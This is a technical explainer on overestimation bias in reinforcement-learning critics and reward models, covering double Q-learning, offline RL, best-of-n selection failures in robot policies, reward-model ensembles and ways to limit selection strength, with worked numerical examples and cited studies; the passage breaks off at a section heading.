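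Even an overestimate of 175 points would do no harm if it were the same for every action. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) uses roulette to show how overestimates can change the ranking of actions. A player can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, which lose about 5 cents on average, or walk away with nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates with γ = 0.95, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67. The bias hardly affected the choice between bets, but it made all of them look better than walking away. Walking away is the only action that ends the game, so no later estimates inflate its value. Q-learning with a table of values eventually converges to the correct values, but 100,000 rounds were far too few in this example.

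Discounting causes a related problem in tasks with a distant goal. A state's value should rise as the robot nears the goal, but when γ is near 1, neighbouring states differ only slightly in value, and a small bias can reverse their order. Thrun and Schwartz show that if taking the maximum adds a bias of c at every step of the path, learning should fail when γ exceeds 1/(1 + c). For c = 0.067, the limit is 0.94. In another scenario, a 60-step path with five actions per state requires errors below about 0.0094, on a scale where reaching the goal is worth 1.

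They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With their most successful type of critic, learning failed completely once γ reached 0.98. One of the less successful critics often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning.

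### Learning from a fixed dataset

A robot that can practise corrects some of its critic's errors. If the critic overrates an action, the robot tries it, gets a worse result than predicted and lowers the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning lacks this check because the critic learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts.

*Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and Zhao, 2025) describes a mismatch between the critic's targets, which use actions chosen by the new policy, and its training data, which contains only recorded actions. Suppose an operator always reached for a cup slowly, and the slightly faster attempts finished sooner and earned more. The critic may extrapolate that reaching twice as fast would be better still, although that speed would knock the cup over. The policy then moves towards the fast reach, and the inflated value of that reach enters the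 targets for the recorded actions leading up to it. The critic's estimates for those earlier actions become wrong too, even though the dataset contains their actual outcomes.

Averaging over more updates doesn't reduce these errors as it does the fresh noise in the table above, because an unrecorded action can stay overrated through every update. More recordings from the same careful operator would not help much either, since they would contain no fast reaches.

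### From a critic to a policy

How much a policy exploits such errors depends on how developers derive it from the critic. One option is advantage-weighted regression on the recorded actions. Another is to sample n new actions from the current policy and imitate the one the critic scores highest. A third is to use the critic's gradient to adjust the policy's parameters so that its actions have higher Q.

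Suppose that the recorded actions in one situation follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the critic's estimate Q rises by one for each unit increase in the action. Weighting the actions by exp(Q/β) with β = 1 moves the average action to 1. Imitating the best of 16 sampled actions moves it to 1.77. Following the critic's gradient keeps increasing the action for as long as Q keeps rising, however far that is from any recorded action.

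*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of updating a policy on fixed datasets. For each simulated control task, the researchers trained 64 policies by plain imitation, 128 by weighted regression on recorded actions, and 64 by following the critic's gradient. All three methods used the same objective for the critic. The critic overestimated the rewards the policies earned in nearly every case. The overestimation was largest for the gradient method, smaller for weighted regression and smallest for imitation. On the hardest tasks, which used a simulated humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom, the gradient method's policies had the highest estimates but performed worst.

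The targets for these critics averaged over the actions of the policy in training, rather than taking an explicit maximum. But a policy that follows the gradient concentrates on actions with high estimates, so averaging over its actions comes close to taking a maximum. When Paine and colleagues froze each policy and trained a new critic for it on the same data, overestimation fell substantially for all three methods. This suggests that much of the overestimation came from the policy and the critic adapting to each other, although the gradient policies still had the largest errors.

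### Training on critic-improved actions

The safest update keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, but if those actions are mediocre, the policy will be too. *Policy Agnostic RL* (Mark, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites Park and colleagues' finding that deriving the policy can be a major bottleneck in offline learning, and that imitating recorded actions fails to extract the best policy the critic could support.

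Policy Agnostic RL (PA-RL) combines best-of-n selection with the critic's gradient. For each state, it samples 32 actions from the current policy and keeps the 10 with the highest estimated values. It then improves each of these with up to 10 small steps along the critic's gradient, accepting a step only if the estimate rises. The policy is trained by supervised learning to imitate either the best result or one drawn with softmax probabilities. The gradient changes the actions and never passes through the policy network, so the method works with almost any kind of policy.

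Mark and colleagues compared PA-RL with earlier methods on eight simulated tasks, in which a four-legged robot crossed mazes or a robot arm completed sequences of household actions. The table shows their average scores out of 100. A diffusion policy produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, while a Gaussian policy draws it from a normal distribution.

| Method | Use of the critic | After training on fixed data | After 1,000 practice episodes |
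|---|---|---|---|
| IDQL | Chooses among samples from a diffusion policy | 62 | 68 |
| DQL | Gradient, diffusion policy | 40 | 47 |
| Cal-QL | Gradient, Gaussian policy | 39 | 79 |
| PA-RL with Cal-QL's critic | Imitation of improved actions, diffusion policy | 71 | 89 |

PA-RL did best, but the methods also differ in their critics and policies. On the three kitchen tasks, Mark and colleagues also ran PA-RL with the type of critic that IDQL uses. Both methods then started at an average of 65; PA-RL finished at 79 and IDQL at 77. With Cal-QL's critic, which lowers its estimates for unfamiliar actions, PA-RL reached 87. Much of PA-RL's lead over IDQL on these tasks therefore seems to come from the critic.

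The evidence for sampling new actions is clearer. On one of the large mazes, Mark and colleagues trained the critic as before but let the policy learn only from weighted recorded actions, and the policy never scored above zero. PA-RL scored 73 before practice and 95 after. Removing the gradient steps made no difference in the same maze, but removing the selection among samples reduced the score to zero. On the most complex arm task, where the recorded actions were less varied, both the gradient steps and the selection helped.

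PA-RL also worked on real robots. OpenVLA, a general robot policy with 7 billion parameters, succeeded in 40% of attempts at moving a toy vegetable onto a plate. PA-RL raised this to 70% after an hour of initial trials and 40 minutes of practice. On a task with a cup and a drying rack, PA-RL raised success from 55% to 90%, while repeated imitation of the robot's own successful attempts resulted in 50% success.

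Mark and colleagues then tested whether a stronger search for high values would do better. They replaced PA-RL's action search with the cross-entropy method, which scores a set of random actions, fits a normal distribution to the best few, samples new actions from it and repeats. The resulting policies scored close to zero on every task tested after offline training. They improved with online training but still scored well below PA-RL.

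Comparing the critic's predicted values with the rewards the robot then received showed that the search had found actions the critic greatly overrated. In one test the rewards were never positive, so no true value could be above zero, yet the predictions became large and positive. The same search also chose the actions used to compute the critic's targets, so the overrated actions could inflate later estimates too.

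Weak search was only part of the cross-entropy method's problem. When it started from samples of a pretrained policy, it did much better and matched PA-RL on some tasks, but it still did worse where the recordings contained several distinct ways of acting. The method fits a single normal distribution, so if some recordings reach around an obstacle on the left and others on the right, it averages them into a motion that hits the obstacle.

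### A robot policy that failed under best-of-n

Sampling only from a pretrained policy avoids the most extreme actions, but it doesn't guarantee safety. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) report a severe failure of best-of-n with MolmoAct2, a 5.5-billion-parameter robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They tested it on four suites of simulated manipulation tasks, each under five visual conditions. Every 10 steps, the robot sampled n short sequences of movements and executed the one the critic scored highest. They used this selection only at action time and did not train the policy on the chosen movements.

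| Suite | Success without selection | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | Apparent advantage, n = 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.22, 0.34, 0.45 |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.22, 0.31, 0.36 |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.25, 0.36, 0.44 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.11, 0.14, 0.17 |

The apparent advantage is the critic's score for the chosen sequence minus its average score for all n. Averaged over the suites, the policy succeeded 75.0% of the time without selection and 4.3% of the time with best-of-four selection. Kim and colleagues checked that they had used the right critic, had not reversed the ranking and had sampled the candidates independently. They attribute the drop to overoptimization. In their view, the critic is reliable only where its training attempts provide enough data, and taking the best of n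 favours unusual candidates that the critic scores too highly.

Accumulated maximisation bias can't be the cause. The critic's targets used the action that the base policy took next in each recorded attempt, so they contained no maximum and didn't depend on the choices of an improved policy. The final score was also made conservative by subtracting half the standard deviation of 10 critics' estimates from their average.

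The rise in apparent advantage is weak evidence for overoptimization, because even with a perfect critic, the best of 16 scores exceeds the average by more than the best of four does. For normally distributed scores, this difference should grow by a factor of 1.72 from n = 4 to n = 16, and it grew by an average factor of 1.74 across the four suites. The fall in success is stronger evidence. A critic that ranked candidates at random would have left success at 75%, so this one must have consistently favoured movements that were worse than average.

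Unusual candidates are also a poor explanation for the result at n = 4. All four candidates came from the base policy, so a kind of movement that the policy produces 1% of the time appears in only about 4% of sets of four. In general, choosing one of n samples can make any outcome at most n times as likely.

In the easiest visual condition, the policy failed 2.8% of the time without selection and 91.8% of the time with the best of four. If a single choice caused each failure, selection could have raised the failure rate to at most 11.2%, four times the original rate. Two choices that build on each other could have multiplied it by 16, to about 45%. The observed rate is about 33 times the original, which requires at least three such choices.

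Repeated choices can lead the robot into an unfamiliar situation even if no single movement is unusual. Suppose each sequence moves the gripper sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the critic slightly prefers movement to the right. Over 25 random choices, the movements mostly cancel, and the gripper typically ends up about 5 mm from where it started. If the rightmost of four sequences is chosen each time, the average displacement is 26 mm. A policy that sees the drift will correct part of it, but by then the robot may be in a position that neither the policy nor the critic has encountered before. This version of the coverage explanation fits the data better, since it requires only the situation reached after several choices to be unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues don't report what the chosen movements had in common, so the error that started the process remains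 unknown.

The same critic did no harm when Kim and colleagues used its gradient to make small corrections to the policy's movements. Three versions averaged between 76.0% and 76.2%. But they had chosen the strength of the correction by its success on the same tasks, which favours settings that did well by chance. When they chose the strength using nine tasks of a suite and tested it on the tenth, the two versions they examined averaged 75.3% and 75.8%, barely above the unmodified policy's 75.0%.

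Gradient-based training was the riskiest method in the comparison by Paine and colleagues, but Kim and colleagues found that using a gradient was safer than choosing among samples. The results probably differ because the earlier method followed the gradient throughout training with nothing to keep the policy near the recordings, while Kim and colleagues limited the correction to a tuned fraction or multiple of the policy's own speed.

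The collapse isn't typical either. With two other robot policies, best-of-n changed the success rate by −0.4 to +1.6 percentage points in each suite. One of those policies also chose a new sequence every 10 steps, so repeated choices alone don't cause a collapse. The critic's errors also have to point in the same direction from one choice to the next.

### The critic's ranking at large n

A large n can be safe if the critic ranks actions well. Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, tested this at action time on a simple problem where the true values are known exactly. The task was to bring a point as close as possible to a goal in one move. One critic learned values by bootstrapping. Another, a contrastive critic, learned to distinguish goals that tend to follow an action from unrelated ones. Each chose from the same sets of 256 candidate actions, 71% of which lay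 outside the range of the training data.

| Selector | Average regret (shortfall from the best candidate) | Choices outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped critic | 0.08 | 1% |
| Random choice | 0.57 | 71% |
| Contrastive critic | 0.98 | 94% |

The bootstrapped critic chose candidates nearly as good as the best one, whereas the contrastive critic did worse than chance, and its choices got worse as the number of candidates grew. Yet contrastive critics scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on the usual test, which measures whether they can recognise which of several goals is the right one for a given action. Best-of-n instead requires them to compare several actions for the same goal.

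Singh also measured how much a single choice affects the return. In a simulated maze, a selector chose one action from 64 candidates, and the same policy then took over regardless of which selector was used. The bootstrapped critic ranked the candidates far better than the contrastive one, but their average returns exceeded those of a random choice by only 0.012 and 0.007, and the difference between the two critics was not statistically clear. This fits the account of the robot collapse, in which the damage comes from repeatedly making similar choices.

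### Softmax and maximum in the critic's targets

Developers can reduce maximisation bias by replacing the maximum in the target with a softmax-weighted average of the estimates. Suppose four actions all have a true value of 1.5, but the critic estimates them at 0, 1, 2 and 3. If errors of this size recurred in every state, the bias would build up as follows with γ = 0.99.

| Rule for the target | Value used | Overestimate in one state | Accumulated limit |
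|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3.00 | 1.50 | 149 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 2.49 | 0.99 | 98 |
| Softmax, β = 4 | 1.81 | 0.31 | 30 |
| Plain average | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |

The temperature limits how much the softmax helps, and when the estimates are right, the softmax can make the target too low. If the four actions are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, a softmax at β = 1 gives a target 0.51 below the value of the best action. That target is correct for a policy that chooses actions by the same softmax, but too low for one that always takes the best action. The rule for the target should therefore match the way the policy will act.

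PA-RL follows this principle with Cal-QL's critic and forms the targets from actions sampled by softmax from the improved candidates. In one maze, Mark and colleagues used unimproved samples from the policy instead. Performance dropped sharply at the start of practice and was less stable, but ended at about the same level. They didn't directly compare softmax targets with a maximum.

Expectile regression, which implicit Q-learning uses, is another compromise. It estimates the ordinary average when its parameter τ is 0.5, and the estimate approaches the maximum as τ nears 1. Chen and colleagues apply it to recorded outcomes, so the critic never has to estimate the value of an unrecorded action. They got their best results with τ between 0.6 and 0.8, which supports an intermediate rule but doesn't show how a softmax would compare.

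A high τ can also lead to overestimates of the value of actions whose outcomes depend on chance. For an outcome that is 1 or 0 with equal probability, the expectile equals τ, so at τ = 0.9 a coin flip worth 0.5 on average gets a value of 0.9. Chen and colleagues prove that when transitions are random, the limit of their method can exceed the best value achievable with the recorded actions. Implicit Q-learning reduces this problem by first averaging over outcomes with ordinary least squares and then applying the expectile to the resulting action values.

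Mark and colleagues compared the two rules for choosing which action the policy should imitate. The table gives the standard deviation of the critic's values across the candidates.

| Task | Imitate the highest-valued action | Imitate an action drawn by softmax | Standard deviation of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, partial | 89.4 | 95.3 | 1.56 |
| Kitchen, complete | 90.3 | 94.5 | 2.66 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 68.0 | 75.2 | 11.54 |
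| CALVIN | 60.7 | 46.6 | 0.02 |

Softmax did better on the three kitchen tasks and much worse on CALVIN, the most complex arm task. Its temperature was 1 on every task, and the values on CALVIN hardly differed at that scale. A candidate two standard deviations above the average was only 4% more likely to be selected than an average one, so the softmax was choosing almost at random. On the mixed kitchen task, the values were so spread out that the softmax would usually have picked the top action anyway, so it is hard to credit softer selection for the seven-point gain. Setting the temperature in proportion to the spread of values would make the comparison fairer.

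## Correcting the scores before selection

A developer can keep best-of-n or softmax weighting as it is and correct the scores it uses. With best-of-n, a correction that makes the winner's score more accurate improves the training data only if it also changes which candidate wins.

### Scoring the winner with a second critic

The winner's score is too high because it still includes the errors that helped the answer win. Scoring the winner with a second critic whose errors are independent avoids this problem, since those errors played no part in the selection.

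| Answer | True reward | Critic A | Critic B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Q | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Critic A picks P and overrates it by 1.4 points. Critic B scores P at 0.9, which is close to the truth, but the developer still trains on P even though Q is better. If the developer took the lower of the two critics' scores for each answer before selection, Q would win.

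The next table gives averages for 16 candidates, assuming that true reward and both critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Winner's average score | Winner's average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Select and score with A | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Select with A, score with B | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Select by the lower of the two | 1.71 | 1.38 |
| Select by the average of the two | 2.16 | 1.44 |

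Averaging the critics' scores produces the best training data here, but it leaves no independent critic to give a fair estimate of the winner's quality. Keeping critic B separate makes sense when that estimate matters, for example when a developer is deciding whether another round of training is worthwhile.

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that selecting on one sample and evaluating on another never overestimates the value of the best option on average. The estimate is exactly right when all options are equally good, which is the worst case for the ordinary maximum. Otherwise it tends to be too low, because the first sample sometimes picks an inferior option. This underestimate can be larger than the overestimate it replaces, and for most common distributions no estimator is unbiased in every case.

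### Twin critics in value learning

Accurate estimates matter more for value functions than for reward models, because each value estimate becomes part of a later training target. Double Q-learning therefore trains two critics. To update one, it selects the next action with the highest value under that critic and takes that action's value from the other critic.

The version for neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) trains only one critic and uses an older copy of it to evaluate the chosen action. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) point out that the copy's errors remain correlated with the original's, so some overestimation persists. They trained two critics on different batches of data and used each one's values in the other's targets. This outperformed the single-critic version on 47 of 57 Atari games and reduced overestimation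 further, but ran 11% slower. The two critics still shared every network layer except the last.

In robot control, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that an older copy helped very little, because the policy changes too slowly for the two versions to differ much. Two separately trained critics did better but still overestimated, since they learned from the same recorded data and from each other's estimates. Their solution was to use the lower estimate in the target:

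r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

This tends to underestimate values. Fujimoto and colleagues consider that much less harmful than overestimation, because the policy avoids actions with low estimates and so the errors spread less. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), however, cites evidence that underestimation can slow learning and do more harm than overestimation. It proposes letting the two critics share an adjustable fraction of their data, which moves the bias smoothly from negative to positive.

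Taking the lower of two estimates also penalises uncertainty. The lower of two independent normal errors averages −0.56 standard deviations, so an action whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 loses 1.13 points on average, while one with a standard deviation of 0.5 loses 0.28. This penalty can change which action ranks first, unlike re-scoring an action after it has been selected.

### Ensembles of reward models

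An ensemble extends this idea to k reward models with scores r̂₁ to r̂_k. A developer can rank answers by the mean score r̄, by the worst-case score

min_i r̂_i,

or by a variance-penalised score

r̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (r̂_i − r̄)²,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose five models all give one answer a score of 2, and give another answer 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The mean favours the disputed answer, at 2.4. Its worst-case score is 1, and its variance-penalised score at λ = 0.5 is 1.28, so both conservative rules favour the answer on which the models agree.

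Scores from different reward models need a common zero before a developer takes the minimum across them. Bradley-Terry training leaves each model's scores for a prompt shifted by an arbitrary constant. If one model scores two answers at 1 and 2 and another scores them at 102 and 101, the minimum always comes from the first model and the second has no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fix this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

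Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported the most encouraging early results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the gold-reward design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. For best-of-n at answer time, they raised n to 12,500. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final true reward by up to about 30% over a single model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were reversed. The two conservative scores, worst-case and variance-penalised, showed no overoptimization over this range. The mean score did show it when the labels were noisy, because one model's large overestimate can still raise an average. In PPO training, the conservative scores also needed a small penalty on distance from the base policy to prevent overoptimization.

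Like other gold-reward experiments, this one couldn't test for biases in human judgement. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models mainly on human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not. The table gives best-of-n win rates against the base policy for summaries of Reddit posts, with selection at answer time and a larger reward model as the judge.

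| Reward model (3 billion parameters) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |

Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually did as well as the conservative scores or better, and that the minimum was generally worse. Coste and colleagues got a different result with noisy labels, but Eisenstein and colleagues tested n only up to 64, and with fewer candidates, a single model's extreme error is less likely to determine which response is selected.

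Every ensemble still had errors that all its members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy against one, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries that left out numbers. The individual reward models all gave these changes higher scores, so the scores gave little sign of a problem.

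A penalty for disagreement can't detect errors of this kind. The robot policy that collapsed under best-of-four used a critic that already had such a penalty.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyze when averaging works for softmax weighting, assuming that the models are independent draws from one training procedure and that their scores are bounded. They prove that as the number of models k grows, the true reward of the softmax target approaches the true reward it would have using r̄, which here denotes the average reward over all the models the procedure could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The limit is the ideal policy if r̄ equals the true reward, but any consistent bias in the training procedure remains in the limiting policy.

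The theorem is more useful for understanding this limit than for estimating how many models a developer needs, because the constant in its bound can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score. With M = 3 and β = 0.25, that is about 10¹¹.

With 16 candidates and an error standard deviation of 1, as before, averaging five models that share half of their error variance raises the winner's true reward from 1.25 to 1.40. Averaging infinitely many such models raises it only to 1.44, while five models with fully independent errors would raise it to 1.61. Beyond a handful of models, making them more different therefore helps more than adding more of them.

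Memory and compute also limit ensembles, since each member can be as large as a language model. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used one network with three output layers and took the lowest of the three scores. In PPO training, this gave about the same true reward as three separate models while using less memory. The separate models came from the same pretrained network, so they probably had similar errors too, and the result doesn't show that a shared network can replace a more diverse ensemble.

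### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Disagreement is an indirect sign that an answer is unlike the critic's training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity more directly. They take a frozen reward model and record its internal representation of an answer at one layer. They then train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce that representation on ordinary answers from the base policy. The predictor does well on the kinds of answer it has seen and poorly on others, so its squared error serves as a measure of how unusual an answer is. The corrected score is

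r̂(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

where T is the reward model's representation and P is the prediction. Training the predictor requires prompts but no human labels.

They tested this at inference time on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with n from 1 to 512. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. MATH-500 contains harder maths, and BIG-Bench Hard covers a wider range of reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

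| Benchmark | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 | Both, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline at large n, and the combined score did slightly better than either part alone. On the harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most ordinary answer worked best. On BIG-Bench Hard, this was also better than not selecting at all. The most ordinary of 512 answers was correct 22% of the time, while an unselected answer was correct at most about 17% of the time, since the best-n column includes n = 1.

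Some of the improvement may come from formatting. Yu and colleagues describe a long, wrong answer that ranked first of 1,000 under the reward model and 996th under the combined score. The answer also lacked the required format, which typical answers follow. A preference for typical answers might help less on open-ended questions, where careful responses don't share a single format.

How well the correction works depends on the predictor's target and size. When the predictor was trained to reproduce a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but were worse at detecting unusual answers, probably because they could also predict the features of answers unlike their training data.

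An unfamiliarity penalty reduces errors on rare kinds of answer, but it can't correct the critic's errors on common ones. If a fifth of the base policy's answers are sycophantic, the predictor will learn to represent sycophancy well, and the penalty on those answers will be small. The penalty is also cruder than replacing each score with its posterior mean, because it subtracts the same amount from an unfamiliar answer whether its score is modest or extreme.

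### When pessimism rejects good answers

A strong penalty on unusual answers can also remove good ones. When a model solves a problem by a method it rarely uses, that solution may be the example it would learn the most from.

Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, use an example with two actions to argue that penalties can reverse the order of the scores. The familiar action is worth 1 and the unfamiliar one is worth 2. The critic overestimates them by 0.01 and 0.1, and the penalties are 0.01 and 0.5. They conclude that the order reverses, but the corrected scores are 1.0 and 1.6, so the better action still ranks first. Their point would hold if the penalty on the unfamiliar action were above 1.1.

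Experiments so far provide only mild evidence of this drawback. Coste and colleagues warn that the worst-case score can reduce performance by being too conservative, and the minimum did poorly in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. On GSM8K with n = 512, Yu and colleagues got their best accuracy, 81.0%, with a penalty weight of 0.8, and got 79.8% with the penalty alone. But these tests measure the quality of the selected answers, so they would miss the loss of rare answers that could have helped the model in later rounds of training.

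The right amount of pessimism also depends on whether new experience can correct the critic's mistakes. Some optimism helps a robot explore as it practises, but it is riskier when the critic learns from a fixed dataset.

### Removing a known bias

When developers know that a reward model favours long answers, they can subtract an estimate of that bias from its scores. This can reduce the effect of length, but it may strengthen selection for another trait.

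Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and neither is related to true reward. Their correlation is −0.5 because longer answers contain more caveats. A reward model adds half a point for each standard deviation of either trait. Softmax weighting shifts a trait's average by its covariance with the score, divided by β. At β = 1, both traits rise by 0.25, because the negative correlation partly cancels the two preferences. If the developer removes the length term, average length falls by 0.25 and average confidence rises by 0.5, twice as much as before, even though the reward model's bias towards confidence hasn't changed.

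In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO. They subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward model's score. The table compares training without a penalty to training with the largest penalty they tried.

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
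| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that shorter answers leave less room for hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower. The experiment can't show how much of the fall in accuracy came from greater confidence and how much from shorter answers.

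They also retested two published corrections for length bias, using best-of-n selection with five reward models. On one set of prompts, the first correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pooled answers to different prompts, but best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before, whether they had originally favoured longer or shorter answers. On GSM8K, all five favoured longer answers after the correction. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. The corrections helped in other cases, and the second improved results with four of the five models.

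Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed evaluation set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another trait or overcorrects, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer. The same corrected reward model can also succeed with one base policy and fail with another, because the result of selection depends on what the base policy writes. They recommend testing corrections on the outputs that selection or training actually produces, with at least two base policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together. This test would still miss a shift to a trait that nobody measured. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.

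### Fresh labels on the selected answers

Developers can also collect new human judgements of the selected answers and retrain the reward model on them. Errors that raise a score are much more common among these answers than in a random sample, so each judgement is more likely to reveal one.

The critic described earlier is accurate except for a fault that adds 10 points to one answer in 1,000. A developer who wants 20 examples of the fault would need to label about 20,000 random answers. Among best-of-16 winners, 1.6% have the fault, so 1,250 labels would be enough. At n = 1,024, 64% have it, so about 31 labels would be enough. The developer still has to generate between 20,000 and 32,000 answers in each case, so labelling winners saves labels but not computation. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts.

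Fresh labels that were not used in the selection also give an unbiased estimate of the winners' quality, for the reason in van Hasselt's proof. If the developer then discards the winners with low fresh labels, the remaining examples should be better on average, but those labels will again overestimate their quality.

The most useful comparisons for retraining pair a winner with an ordinary answer to the same prompt. If annotators compare only winners and both answers in a pair share a flaw, their choice doesn't show how much that flaw should lower an answer's score. Once the new reward model stops overrating the flaw, selection will favour whatever else the model overrates, so developers need to repeat the process.

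Later rounds usually add less benefit. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated, the second round adds as much as the third and fourth combined. Wolf and colleagues also found diminishing gains. Both studies used a gold model whose labels cost almost nothing, whereas a real developer must pay annotators and wait for their judgements in every round.

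The new labels must also come from a source that doesn't share the critic's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues had other reward models rescore the best-of-n winners, and those built on the same pretrained model as the reward model that picked the winners gave noticeably higher scores than those built on different ones. An AI judge closely related to the critic may therefore repeat the critic's mistakes. Human annotators avoid that problem, but relabelling can't remove their biases, such as a preference for long answers.

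## Limiting the strength of selection

Weaker selection limits how far any mistake in a critic's scores can shift the training data, though it also gives up some real improvement. Unlike correcting the scores, it doesn't require the developer to have some idea what the mistakes are.

### Smaller n, higher β and fewer rounds

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as common, so a flaw found in one answer in 1,000 can appear in at most 1.6% of best-of-16 winners and 25.6% of best-of-256 winners. In reward weighting, raising β limits the effect of score differences. If a prompt's scores span 5 points, the top candidate gets 148 times the weight of the bottom one at β = 1 and 12 times at β = 2.

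Dropping a round can weaken selection more than reducing n. Three ideal rounds of best-of-16 with the same critic are equivalent to best-of-4,096. Halving n in every round reduces this to best-of-512, while dropping the last round reduces it to best-of-256. For softmax weighting, going from three rounds to two raises the effective temperature from β/3 to β/2.

Raychev and colleagues' results also support stopping early, since their policies got worse after peaking. But those policies learned from a new pair at every step, so the results are only indirect evidence for fewer rounds of best-of-n.

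### Setting the strength with true labels

The critic's own scores can't show when to stop strengthening selection. The best of 32 candidates always scores at least as high as the best of the first 16, even if the critic's scores are random. Lowering β also raises the average score whenever the scores differ. In the earlier example with familiar and unfamiliar answers, the winners' scores kept rising after their true reward had begun to fall.

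To choose n, a developer needs true labels on prompts kept out of the critic's training data. The simplest procedure is to use the critic to pick the best of n answers at several values of n, then have people compare each pick with an unselected answer. If people's preference for the picks stops growing between two values of n, the larger value isn't worth using.

Labelling every candidate lets a developer test many settings at once. Suppose a developer has true labels for 16 candidates per prompt. The average true reward at any β is the average of these labels under the softmax weights. For best-of-4, the critic's top-ranked candidate would win in 25% of random sets of four, the second-ranked in 20%, and so on, so the average true reward is the average of the labels weighted by these percentages. For much larger n, labelling only the winners takes fewer labels.

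A developer can detect a collapse with a modest number of labels, but can't locate the exact peak. If the winners' true reward has a standard deviation of 1, then with 100 labels at each n, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.14, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.8. Detecting a difference of 0.1 reliably would take about 1,600 labels at each n, but a developer loses little by choosing wrongly between settings that close. The average at the chosen setting will also be slightly too high because of the winner's curse, so the developer needs fresh labels to estimate it fairly.

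These labels measure the quality of the training examples, but the developer cares about the quality of the trained model. Zhou and colleagues found that their model's gain was almost proportional to the share of correct training solutions, which is a reason to expect better examples to produce a better model. The developer could test this directly by doing short training runs at two or three settings and labeling the trained models' answers.

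Using the same n for every prompt is also a compromise, because n should be large when the base policy rarely gives a good answer and small when the critic badly overrates a rare answer.

### Coverage and the rare answer

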